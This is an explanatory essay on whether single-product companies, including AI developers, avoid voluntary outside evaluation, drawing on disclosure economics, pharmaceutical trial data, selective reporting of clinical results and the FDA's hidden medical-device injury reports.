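# Do single-product companies avoid outside testing? Firm size, product range and AI developers' willingness to be examined

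## Why a company might prefer not to be tested

A voluntary evaluation is a test or review by an outside party that the company is free to refuse. For example, a medical software vendor may let a university hospital try its product on the hospital's own scans, or an AI developer may give a government institute access to a model weeks before release. No law requires either company to agree, and many companies refuse.

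A company that sells only one product seems likely to be more reluctant to have it tested than a company that sells fifty. If a test goes badly, the first company has nothing to fall back on, while the second can withdraw the product that failed and keep selling the rest. Economists have spent some forty years studying when sellers reveal the quality of what they sell, and their work gives reasons to expect this pattern as well as reasons to expect the opposite.

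### Size and concentration

Firm size means a company's revenue, staff or market value. Product concentration means the share of a company's value that depends on one product or one family of closely related products. A single-product firm has very high product concentration, whatever its size. A diversified firm draws its value from several unrelated products.

| | Single-product firm | Diversified firm |
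|---|---|---|
| Small | A start-up whose only product is software that reads chest X-rays | A family business that makes laboratory scales, garden tools and valves |
| Large | Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models) | Microsoft |

Anthropic and OpenAI are in Microsoft's size group, but nearly everything each company sells, from chat subscriptions to coding tools, runs on one family of language models. A damaging finding about those models would affect almost all of the company's revenue, leaving it exposed in the same way as the X-ray start-up.

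Size and product range are hard to separate in most data, because companies with one product are usually young and small, and because public records list revenue and headcount far more often than each product's share of the company's value. American company accounts help by breaking sales down by line of business. Monk (2011), in *Corporate Form and Proprietary Costs of Voluntary Disclosure*, a finance dissertation, notes that in 2008 Microsoft reported five lines of business with total sales of $60.4 billion, while Google, also a very large company, reported a single line with sales of $21.8 billion. Even these accounts don't fully separate size from product range, though. Monk relays an argument that larger firms report more lines partly because of the filing rules, which set a 10% threshold for listing a line separately.

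A small one-product company may turn down a test because it depends on a single product and fears ruin, or because it is too small to spare the money and staff. Outsiders see the same refusal in either case, so they can confuse the effect of concentration with the effect of size.

### If buyers assume the worst

The economics of disclosure naturally starts with an argument that refusing to disclose should not work at all. Suppose five vendors sell software that reads X-rays, worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a hospital. Each vendor knows its own figure, while the hospital knows the five figures but not which vendor has which. If no vendor discloses its figure, the hospital will pay any of them the average, 60.

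The vendor whose product is worth 100 does better by publishing a test result, so it publishes. The other four products are worth 50 on average, so the vendor worth 80 publishes too. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the vendor worth 60 publishes. That lowers the average to 30, and the vendor worth 40 follows. The hospital can then work out that the one silent vendor's product is worth 20.

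Economists call this unravelling. All but the worst sellers disclose their quality, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. Two papers from the same year established the result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, examined the harder case of a lone seller with a new product, where no better competitor exists to start the process. Suppose a seller of boxed apples may be vague but may not lie, and a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. The buyer's suspicion therefore pushes the seller to disclose, as competition did among the five vendors.

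Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

Neither proof depends on product concentration. A one-product company with a middling product should publish as readily as a conglomerate, because staying silent would hurt it more than the result would. If unravelling held in real markets, the common-sense prediction would be wrong.

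### Where the argument breaks down

The basic result often does not hold. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, lists eight assumptions that it requires. Three bear directly on testing: disclosure costs nothing, sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

The first reason is cost. If a credible test costs each X-ray vendor 15, the vendor worth 40 nets only 25 by publishing. It earns more by staying silent alongside the vendor worth 20, because the hospital pays each of them the average of 30. The three better vendors still publish. Silence therefore suggests fairly low quality, but not necessarily the lowest, and the quality above which vendors publish rises with the price of the test. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that the expense weighs most on small companies: when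 American regulators extended disclosure rules to firms whose shares traded on the over-the-counter bulletin board, the added cost forced smaller firms out of that market. This is an effect of size, but it would look like an effect of concentration in a dataset where the small firms are also the single-product firms.

A seller can more safely stay silent about its product when buyers think it may not know the results itself. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that must pay to find out how dangerous their own product is, at a cost that varies between firms and that buyers can't observe. Buyers think less of a silent firm's product, but they don't assume the worst, because the firm may never have run the test. In the X-ray market, suppose that publishing is still free but each vendor has only an even chance of knowing its own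 figure. A hospital that allows for the chance that a silent vendor doesn't know its figure, as well as the chance that it is hiding a poor one, will pay about 51 for its product. That is more than 40, so the two weaker vendors will not publish their figures even if they know them.

A company that tests its product in private can withhold a bad result and look as if it never tested. It can't do this once it enters a public test under its own name, because everyone knows a result exists. The strongest reason to refuse an outside examiner may therefore be that the company already has a fair idea of what the result would be. Polinsky and Shavell also find that firms test more in private when they are free to withhold the results than when they must publish them.

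Milgrom considers a related case in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports only the most favourable items and withholds the rest, which is called selective reporting. Milgrom's buyer sees through this and assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one shown. Real buyers are less careful, as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) suggests. Volunteers played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they didn't see, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld closely matched those expectations.

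The same pattern appears in markets. Before American law required nutrition labels, many producers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle. In a study that Dranove and Jin review, the dressings with the most fat lost significant sales once labels became mandatory. Shoppers had evidently not assumed that unlabeled dressings were the fattiest, even though fat content is cheap to measure and the measurement is credible.

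Buyers may also be unable to read a certificate when a company does produce one. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, build this into a model of two competing AI providers. (A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, like a car repair or much medical advice.) Each provider chooses between a fast, cheap, error-prone model and a reliable one that costs more and runs more slowly. A reliable provider can buy certification, which is always truthful. Only a fraction λ of users understands it, and that fraction grows with the amount of certification x:

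λ = λ₀ + ρx

Here λ₀ is the share of users who could recognise reliability without certification, and ρ measures how much certification helps. If reliability is worth v to each user and slowness makes the product worth ℓ less, users on average perceive an advantage of λv − ℓ, although every user of the reliable product gets the full v. If c is the extra running cost per user and t measures how strongly users prefer one provider for reasons such as habit, the reliable provider's profit is (3t + λv − ℓ − c)²/18t, before subtracting the certification cost of kx²/2 and the fixed cost of building the model.

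An example with invented numbers illustrates how much of the incentive to build a reliable model can be lost. Let v = 200, ℓ = 20, c = 20, t = 100, k = 100 and ρ = 0.5, and suppose a fifth of users recognise reliability unaided. Two error-prone providers earn 50 each. If one switches to the reliable model, it does best by buying enough certification to raise the share of users who understand its reliability to 39%, and it then earns about 56 before building costs. It will therefore not build the reliable model if doing so costs more than about 6. If every user could judge reliability without help, that limit would be about 68. For any building cost between roughly 12 and 83, the only equilibrium in which providers don't choose at random has two error-prone products, even though society would be better off with one reliable provider. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

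The paper notes that this is not a full model of unravelling, since users draw no conclusions from a provider's silence. Both providers also start out identical, so the model can't show whether a one-product firm behaves differently. It does show that a company with a good product may skip an honest certificate because too few customers would know how to use it.

A high-quality firm can have other reasons not to disclose its quality. Hotz and Xiao show that even free disclosure can hurt such a firm when customers have varied tastes, because better-informed customers compare products more closely and competing firms end up cutting prices. Dranove and Jin report that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, disclosed their quality through the main accrediting body, and that some submitted data but told the body not to publish their results by name.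 Among the plans that submitted data, those that allowed publication scored better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality.

### What product range changes

Once silence is a workable choice, the number of products a company sells can matter, most obviously because one failure could ruin a single-product firm. A diversified firm whose product fails loses that product's profits, but a single-product firm may also lose its next round of funding, its best staff and its ability to pay for a second attempt. A diversified firm can cover the loss from its other businesses, and, as the economist Jeremy Stein argued, its headquarters can move money from weak projects to strong ones.

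Limited liability can make a company more or less willing to be tested. Its owners can lose only what they have put into it, and whatever the company can't pay falls on its creditors or the people it has harmed. A start-up with three months of cash left has little to lose, so its owners may welcome a risky public test that an established company would avoid. But the same limit gives the owners of a one-product company less reason to look for dangers early, because if an untested product injures many people, the damages may far exceed what the company owns.

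Customers may also push a single-product firm towards testing. Grossman argues that a full warranty can replace disclosure where quality is too hard to describe or verify. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must pay for all the harm their products do, buyers stop caring about the risk and firms gain nothing by hiding it. Both arguments hold only if the seller can pay. A company whose only product has just failed is less likely than a conglomerate to be able to pay refunds, so a cautious hospital has more reason to ask it for an independent test.

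Reputational spillover, the damage that one product's failure does to a company's other products, gives a diversified firm a reason to avoid testing that a single-product firm doesn't have. Dranove and Jin use *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, which chronicled problems with the Chevrolet Corvair, to show that bad reviews can bring down established brands. A technology giant that enters a minor medical product in a public test risks losing customers' trust in its cloud services, phones and office software, possibly for a product that earns it very little.

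Tests also carry fixed costs, such as the fee, the engineers who prepare the system and the lawyers who read the contract. Firm size matters more than product range here, because a large single-product firm can absorb these costs as easily as a large diversified one. A wide range helps mostly when the products are related enough to share staff, as when one clinical team handles ten medical devices.

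The certification gain is what a company gets from passing a credible public test, such as higher prices, new customers or contracts. It should be largest for a company nobody has heard of. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional wisdom that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. They also describe Xiao's study of child care centres, which found that parents relied on both reputation and accreditation, but responded less to accreditation when a centre was old. Firms with a good reputation sometimes skip certification because they don't need it.

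The gain also depends on the test being credible. One study in the survey found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because the issuer did little checking. Obscurity also differs from concentration. A start-up with one product is usually both obscure and concentrated, but OpenAI is well known, so it has less to gain from a test that introduces it to customers.

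The last reason is that test results could inform competitors. When a company with one line of business publishes a figure about itself, rivals know which business it describes, whereas a diversified firm's figure combines several businesses. Monk tested this idea using American companies' voluntary earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2008. In an average year, more than 30% of diversified firms issued a forecast, compared with fewer than 22% of firms with a single line of business.

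The gap remained after Monk controlled for size, recent performance, volatile earnings and exposure to lawsuits; having several lines of business raised the chance of a forecast by about seven percentage points. Larger firms also forecast more, and Monk measured that effect separately, which most studies don't do. Monk also argues that investors penalize focused firms less for staying silent, because they know such a firm has a legitimate reason to keep its figures from rivals and so don't assume it is hiding something bad.

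The finding is somewhat fragile. In late 2000 the American securities regulator adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which barred managers from giving important information to selected outsiders before the public. Forecasts then became much more common among all kinds of firms. When Monk allowed for the change, the difference between diversified and focused firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Monk also found no consistent pattern of focused firms making their forecasts late, vague or inaccurate.

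It is less clear how far the result applies to product tests. A diversified firm's earnings forecast hides detail by combining several businesses, whereas a product test covers only one product. A report on how often an X-ray program misses a tumour is equally useful to competitors whether the program's owner sells one product or fifty. A single-product firm still has more at stake in that report, since its whole business depends on the program, but diversified firms mostly lose the particular advantage that Monk identifies.

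### A rule of thumb with numbers

A simple rule puts these forces on one scale. Let p be the chance that the product passes, G the certification gain, L the loss on the product itself if it fails, K the further loss to the rest of the firm, and C the cost of taking part. If refusing costs nothing, a company that cares only about its average return should seek the test when

pG > (1 − p)(L + K) + C

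The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss plus the cost, which the company pays whatever the result. In this example, the product has an 80% chance of passing, and L = 50 and C = 2 throughout.

| Company | G | K | Expected gain | Expected loss plus cost | Decision | Chance of passing at which it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-product firm | 20 | 30 | 16 | 18 | Refuse | Above 82% |
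| Diversified firm | 20 | 10 | 16 | 14 | Accept | Above 78% |
| Diversified firm with a strong spillover | 20 | 100 | 16 | 32 | Refuse | Above 89% |
| Unknown single-product firm | 40 | 30 | 32 | 18 | Accept | Above 68% |

The first two rows match the common-sense prediction. Failing the test does the single-product firm more harm beyond the product itself (K is 30 instead of 10), which is enough to change the decision. But a diversified firm with a famous name can easily have the largest K of all, and an unknown single-product firm agrees to be tested because passing is worth twice as much to it.

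Small changes in a firm's circumstances can also change its decision. The rule assumes that a firm loses nothing by refusing, and unravelling is a theory of why it would lose something. If customers' suspicion would make the single-product firm in the first row lose more than 2 by refusing, the firm accepts the test. It also accepts if there is an even chance that the fault would come to light anyway, since refusing then avoids only half of the expected loss, and the right side of the rule falls from 18 to 10. If the firm could take the test in secret and hide a failure, it would compare 16 with 2 and take the test, at least until customers caught on.

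Companies can be boldest about testing when limited liability caps their owners' losses. An unknown start-up with a 30% chance of passing and a gain of 40 if it passes has an expected gain of 12. If failure could cost its owners the full 80, the expected cost is 58 and they refuse the test. If their whole stake in the company is worth only 10, the expected cost is 9 and they go ahead, even though the product will probably fail.

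All of these figures are invented, and the answer depends on them, so theory alone cannot settle whether concentration makes a company more or less wary of testing. Concentration makes a company warier when the threat of ruin is larger than the spillover a diversified rival would suffer, and less wary when the spillover is larger, though a large enough gain from certification can outweigh both. Finding out which case is typical requires evidence of how companies have behaved, and the useful evidence comes from industries where one can tell a small company from a concentrated one.

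## Cancer drugs and clinical trials: one-drug firms compared with large companies

Outsiders can follow a drug from its first human test to the pharmacy. Trade databases list the drugs each company is testing and the stage each has reached, so researchers can compare companies that have one drug with companies that have dozens.

Phase I trials test a drug's safety, typically in fewer than 30 people. Phase II trials test up to a few hundred patients for signs that the drug works. Phase III trials measure its benefits and harms in up to several thousand patients, and American regulators rely mainly on these trials when deciding whether the company may sell the drug.

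A clinical trial is only partly a voluntary evaluation. The company runs it and can't sell the drug without it, but can stop after any phase. Each further phase is expensive and may end in failure. Among large companies' drugs that entered trials between 1983 and 1994, the average Phase II trial cost about $24 million and the average Phase III trial about $86 million (in 2000 dollars). A company with a single drug has to choose between taking that risk and giving up its only product.

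### Pressing on with the only drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared how publicly traded companies made this choice for 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Cancer drugs suit the comparison because their trials share a simple measure of success, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink. Mature firms, which had drugs on the market or about to reach it, sponsored 139 of the drugs. Early-stage firms, which had no drug on the market and often only one in development, sponsored the other 96.

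The early-stage firms went ahead with Phase II more often than the mature firms did, and fewer of their drugs then reached Phase III. If fear of ruin made companies avoid tests, the early-stage firms should have hesitated before Phase II.

| | Mature firms | All early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with under $30 million in cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
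| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 59 (61.4%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 8 (13.6%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Tumours shrank in an average of 12% of patients in the mature firms' Phase II trials and 6% in the early-stage firms' trials. The figure was 4% for early-stage firms with plenty of cash. Of the drugs that had reached Phase II within two years, regulators had approved 28.6% of the mature firms' and 8.5% of the early-stage firms' by the time of the study.

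The tumour figures are the least reliable part of the study. Guedj and Scharfstein had results for 201 Phase II trials but could not find any for trials that stopped early or went unpublished. Among the drugs that had moved quickly, the unadjusted difference in tumour response between mature and early-stage firms was not statistically significant. The difference in how often drugs reached Phase III was highly significant, and so was the cash-rich firms' poor tumour response after adjustment for differences between the drugs.

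Having cash seems to have made the early-stage firms more willing to take risks. Those with the most cash moved into Phase II most often, even though owners with limited liability have most reason to gamble when the money is nearly gone. Early-stage firms with less cash had to persuade someone else to pay for the next trial, and they moved into Phase II only slightly more often than the mature firms.

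The cash comparison also helps to separate the effects of size and concentration. Guedj and Scharfstein did not know how much of each firm's value came from one drug, so they counted a firm as early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million, which is a measure of size. Among these small firms, those with more cash had the worse record, which suggests that lack of money alone does not explain why a small company might pick or run its trials badly.

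The study leaves out 65 candidates from privately held companies, where product concentration is probably highest. Guedj and Scharfstein suspect that venture capital funds backed many of these companies, but can't say whether that would have made the companies more or less likely to continue with weak drugs. Such investors release money in stages, which gives them chances to stop a weak drug, but they may also want a drug in late trials so that they can take the company public.

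### What managers lose by stopping

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple model. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of carrying on after a success, I the cost of the trial and A the amount the drug would fetch if the company dropped it now. Shareholders do best if the company starts the trial only when

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who also gets a private benefit b from keeping the project alive will start the trial when

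pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X = 200, I = 24 and A = 6. Shareholders want the trial only if the drug has at least a 15% chance of success, but a manager with b = 10 will run it if the chance is at least 10%. Drugs with a chance between 10% and 15% therefore enter Phase II at the shareholders' expense. They are the weakest drugs in Phase II, so they lower the average result.

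Outside investors can prevent some of this. A firm with no cash must raise the whole 24, and investors will provide it only if the drug's chance is at least 12%, but a firm that already has 24 doesn't need them. Conter and Ion found in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* that lack of funding accounted for 2.2% of trial terminations in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. Investors' reluctance now ends more trials than it used to, though it may end trials of good drugs as well as bad ones.

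The private benefit may come from skills that are worth little outside one company or research project. It may also be over-optimism, which has the same effect in the formula. The trial data can't separate these explanations, but they would lead to different responses to outside testing. A manager who overrates the drug should welcome an independent test, while one who knows the drug is weak but needs the job has good reason to delay it.

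Project managers in a large company are similarly attached to their projects, but their superiors decide which ones continue. Jeremy Stein's 1997 argument about headquarters rests on this difference. If investors fund ten companies with one project each, the manager of a poor project will keep spending, because returning the money means losing the company. If one company owns all ten projects and can't afford to continue them all, its headquarters can drop the worst, fund the best and still have a company to run. Economists call this way of allocating money within a company an internal capital market.

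A manager with only one project has a lot at stake in it. Conter and Ion drew drugs at random from a large commercial database and found that portfolios of one drug ended with no approval 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% for portfolios of 20. A company with 20 drugs can therefore let most of them fail. But companies that move money between their own divisions can also waste it. Guedj and Scharfstein cite several studies in which companies used the profits of growing divisions to prop up stagnant ones.

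Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the early-stage firms were pursuing more valuable drugs, which would have justified accepting a higher risk of failure. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature firms' drugs, judging by how many earlier candidates worked in the same way, and allowing for novelty and market size hardly changed the results. The early-stage firms' drugs that reached the market also sold less, averaging $108 million in the third year against $204 million for the mature firms' drugs. The sales comparison is rough because only seven of the early-stage firms' drugs had got that far.

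### Experience and the quality of the drugs

Reluctance to stop can't explain everything in these results. The early-stage firms tested a larger share of their drugs in Phase II, so if their drugs and trials had been as good as the mature firms', they should have found at least as large a share worth taking to Phase III. Only 8 of their 96 candidates (8%) got there within the time limits, against 22 of the mature firms' 139 (16%). A shortage of money for Phase III probably wasn't the reason, since the firms with the most cash sent only one drug forward. Either the early-stage firms' drugs were weaker from the start, or the firms were worse at developing them.

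Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, point to experience. They used data on about 1,900 drugs from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000, and they counted how many drugs a firm had already worked on in each phase. A firm with one earlier drug had a predicted 69% chance of getting through Phase II, while a firm with 25 had an 81% chance. In Phase III, the predicted chance rose from 51% for a firm with one earlier drug to 81% for a firm with 30. (These rates are high partly because the study counts each disease that a drug targets separately, and companies tend to try promising drugs on more diseases.)

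In Phase I, a drug's chance of advancing fell slightly with the firm's experience, from 94% to 90%. Danzon and colleagues suggest that experienced firms may screen their drugs more strictly at that stage, which fits both Stein's argument and their own.

The evidence that experience improves success rates is inconclusive. When Danzon and colleagues allowed each of the 22 largest firms to have its own success rate, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant, so something else about those firms may have produced their better results. Experience also can't easily explain why early-stage firms with more cash did worse than those with less, since neither group had yet brought a drug to market.

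Danzon and colleagues also found some evidence that firms that focused on a few areas of medicine did better in Phase III trials than firms whose drugs spanned many. This focus differs from product concentration, because a company can have twenty drugs that all treat heart disease.

In a later study, *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) tried to measure the quality of companies' drugs and the strictness of their standards separately. They began at an earlier stage, with 3,311 projects that entered laboratory and animal testing between 1980 and 1994. In their model, a company starts human trials only if the drug's chance of approval exceeds a minimum, which equals the extra cost of development divided by the extra revenue from an approved drug. To separate this minimum from the quality of the drugs, they assume that market size, competition and a stock-market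 listing affect the minimum but not whether a drug works.

| Type of company | Projects per company | Lowest acceptable chance of approval | Chance that a project enters human trials | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established drug companies | 49 | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Older biotech companies | 8 | 11% | 44% | 19% |
| Younger biotech companies | 6 | 3% | 30% | 7% |
| Smaller drug companies | 3 | 31% | 55% | 43% |

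All the percentages are estimates from the model. The younger biotech companies, which date from 1988 or later, had the lowest standard for taking a drug into human trials and the weakest drugs. The low standard fits Guedj and Scharfstein's account but is only borderline statistically significant. The evidence that their drugs were weaker is firmer. Because of those weaker drugs, they took a smaller share of projects into human trials than the established companies did, despite their lower standard.

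Arora and colleagues offer three explanations, any of which may be partly true. Young biotech companies may be worse at inventing drugs. Their managers may push weak drugs forward because of bad incentives, poor judgement or a taste for risk. Or biotech products may face higher regulatory hurdles than ordinary drugs.

The figures suggest that being small does not in itself lower a drug company's standards. The smaller companies, which were outside the world's top 50 by sales and had the fewest projects each, set the highest standards. The comparison is imperfect because they typically did much less research and worked on different diseases. The older biotech companies, such as Genentech and Amgen, set nearly the same standards as the established companies. By then they had products to sell and more to lose from an expensive failure.

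Large companies can also unintentionally give their managers the same incentives as managers at one-drug firms. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied 42 of the 50 largest drug companies between 2006 and 2020. The share of these companies that tied managers' pay to research goals, such as moving drugs into the next phase, rose from about 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020.

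At companies that paid managers this way, the companies' own drugs did worse in Phase II relative to drugs they had licensed. The gap showed no clear trend before the pay schemes began and widened afterwards, which suggests that managers were sending weaker drugs forward to meet their targets. "If you reward progression, you will get progression," said Hal Barron, describing the problem when he was head of research at the drug company GSK.

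Stein's argument assumes that the people choosing between projects don't gain from any particular one. A bonus for each drug that advances breaks that assumption, however many drugs the company has. In a one-drug company the assumption almost never holds, because the managers who decide whether to continue would lose their jobs if they stopped.

### Avoiding a test and discounting its result

A company avoids a test if it chooses not to find out how good its product is, or not to let others find out. It discounts a test if it sees a poor result and continues with the product anyway. The early-stage cancer firms did not avoid Phase II, since they tested a larger share of their candidates than the mature firms did. The share was even larger when they could pay for the trials themselves.

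The evidence that managers at early-stage firms discounted bad news is less direct. Tumour response and side effects in Phase I did not significantly predict which drugs went on to Phase II. Guedj and Scharfstein instead infer from the poor Phase II results that these managers had been too willing to continue.

The industry's rules help to explain why these firms pressed on. A drug company that refuses the next trial can't sell its drug, whereas the rule of thumb for voluntary tests assumed that a company loses nothing by refusing. For a firm with only one drug, refusing can therefore be as final as failing. Going ahead at least keeps the firm in business for a while, since on average more than two years passed between the start of Phase II and the start of Phase III.

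Although fear of losing its only product pushes a one-drug company into compulsory trials, the same fear could push a company away from a test it can skip while still selling its product. The cancer trials therefore count against the broad idea that single-product firms avoid any test that might ruin them, but they don't refute the narrower prediction that such firms avoid voluntary evaluation.

Drug firms also accept voluntary outside review. Many sell part of the rights to a drug to a larger company, which can examine the evidence before it pays. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5% of the early-stage firms' candidates had some kind of partnership by the time of the Phase I trial. A firm that needs money and a sales force gains a good deal by passing such a review, much as an unknown company gains from certification.

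How well partners screen drugs is less clear. Guedj and Scharfstein found that early-stage firms with partners moved into Phase II about as often as those without. Danzon and colleagues found that projects from firms with three or fewer drugs were 13 percentage points more likely than average to get through Phase II with a large partner, and 17 points more likely with a medium-sized one. Danzon and colleagues can't tell whether the partners chose better drugs or helped to run better trials.

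In Phase I, however, small firms' projects with medium-sized partners did 9 points worse than average. Some small firms may have been passing their worst drugs to partners who knew less about them. Arora and colleagues checked their own sample for this problem and found no sign that companies licensed out worse drugs than they kept.

### Which results reach the public

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, give a clearer view of discounting because they observed both the Phase II result and the decision that followed it. They collected 12,621 results from 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. Each result has a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant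 if its p-value is below 5%, and a company usually needs significant results to win approval. If companies tamper with results or hide them, the p-values should show signs of it around that threshold.

The study separates the ten drug companies with the largest revenues from all other companies. In Phase III trials by companies outside the top ten, the number of results jumped at the 5% significance threshold and stayed higher beyond it. Neither group had a cluster of results just past the threshold, as would be expected if researchers were adjusting results that narrowly missed significance.

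Adda and colleagues see this jump as a sign of selective reporting, because it would appear if companies left some non-significant results off the register. The top ten companies' results showed a smaller jump that was not statistically significant. Neither group showed a meaningful jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

Significant results were also more common in Phase III than in Phase II, by 21.9 percentage points for the top ten companies and 25.8 points for the others. Some gap would appear even if every company published all its results, because companies drop drugs that do badly in Phase II. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs have significant Phase II results, and companies continue with half of those but only a quarter of the other 60. Phase III then includes 35 drugs, 20 of which had significant Phase II results. If every drug repeats its earlier performance, the share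 of significant results rises from 40% to 57%.

Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation. To measure it, they matched Phase II trials with later Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the Phase II result. They then calculated how large the gap would be if selective continuation were its only cause.

For the top ten companies, selective continuation explained about 85% of the gap, and the remaining 3.4 points could be chance. For the other companies, it explained only 29% and left 18.4 points. These companies were much more likely than the top ten to continue to Phase III, especially after weak Phase II results, so they had filtered out fewer poor drugs. Yet their Phase III results looked better than the drugs' Phase II results would predict. The method assumes that a drug does about as well in Phase III as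 in a similar Phase II trial, so the 18.4 points are not a direct count of hidden failures.

This seems to conflict with Guedj and Scharfstein, who found that early-stage firms were less likely than mature firms to take a drug from Phase II to Phase III, but the two studies compare different groups. Adda and colleagues count every company outside the top ten as small, and many of those companies sell several products. They also match trials without requiring the same company to run both, so a drug that a start-up sold to a larger firm after Phase II can still count as continued.

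Adda and colleagues tried 56 definitions of a large company, ranging from the top seven to the top 20 by revenue, drug sales, research spending or number of trials. Selective continuation never explained more than 44% of the gap for the smaller companies. Even under the widest definition, the company ranked 21st in the world counts as small, so the study is poor evidence about product concentration, although it is good evidence about size.

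Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose if caught, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, large companies are more honest about their trials because they fear that being caught misreporting on one drug would damage their reputation for others.

Withholding results is often illegal as well as misleading. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main outcome data, and regulators can fine them more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%. Regulators had apparently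 taken no action against sponsors that had not complied.

Sponsors that ran many trials complied far more often. DeVito and colleagues divided sponsors into four groups by the number of trials they had registered. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the group with the most trials had 17 times the odds of reporting results as the group with the fewest, and 12 times the odds of reporting them on time. Odds are the probability of reporting divided by the probability of not reporting, so if the least active sponsors reported 30% of their results, 17 times the odds would mean that the most active reported 88%.

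Administrative capacity may explain much of this difference. A company with hundreds of trials can employ people to file results, while a first-time sponsor may struggle with the forms or miss the deadline. The smallest sponsors also include universities and hospitals, which have no product to protect. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of non-commercial sponsors outside government. But companies were less likely than other sponsors to report a trial once it was overdue, which could mean that they more often miss deadlines on purpose.

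DeVito and colleagues note that in Europe, too, sponsors with many trials were more likely to report results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials and found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of them. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* found nearly the same split among trials in Hungary, at 73.1% and 11.1%.

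Some of the largest companies have had poor records of reporting trial results. In October 2016, *The TrialsTracker*, an automated audit, found no results for 285 of Sanofi's 435 trials (66%) and 201 of Novartis's 534 (38%), compared with 27.2% for all the companies in the audit. The audit can't show whether one-drug firms did better, because it covered only sponsors with more than 30 trials, as *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* explains.

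One-drug firms can also be missing from the American figures because a company may apply to delay posting results for a drug that regulators have not yet approved. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials whose sponsors had obtained such a delay. A firm whose only drug is still in development may therefore be able to legally keep a bad result off the register for a time.

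## Medical devices: hidden injury reports and a voluntary inspection programme

For about twenty years, some device makers in the United States could legally keep reports of problems with their products out of public view. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices, normally within 30 days. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began to let makers of certain devices ask for an exemption from reporting each event individually. Exempt companies instead sent the agency summaries, usually every quarter, and the agency kept these in a separate database that it didn't publish.

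The exemption began as a way to reduce paperwork, according to *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the 2019 KFF Health News investigation that made it widely known. About 15 FDA staff had thousands of reports a month to review, many nearly identical, and summaries made it easier to spot new problems. Companies still had to report deaths publicly, with a narrow exception for some heart valves.

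The public record could therefore be badly misleading. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. A former manager at a device company told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when comparing products for a doctor. The regulator had permitted this selective reporting, and few buyers could have allowed for it because hardly anyone outside the companies knew the hidden database existed. Even Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, had never heard of it.

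In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and released about six million reports. MAUDE had collected nine million over the same period.

### Who used the exemption

In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, counted 108 exemptions since 1997. By the end only 13 manufacturers still had one, for dental implants, implanted defibrillators or pacemaker electrodes.

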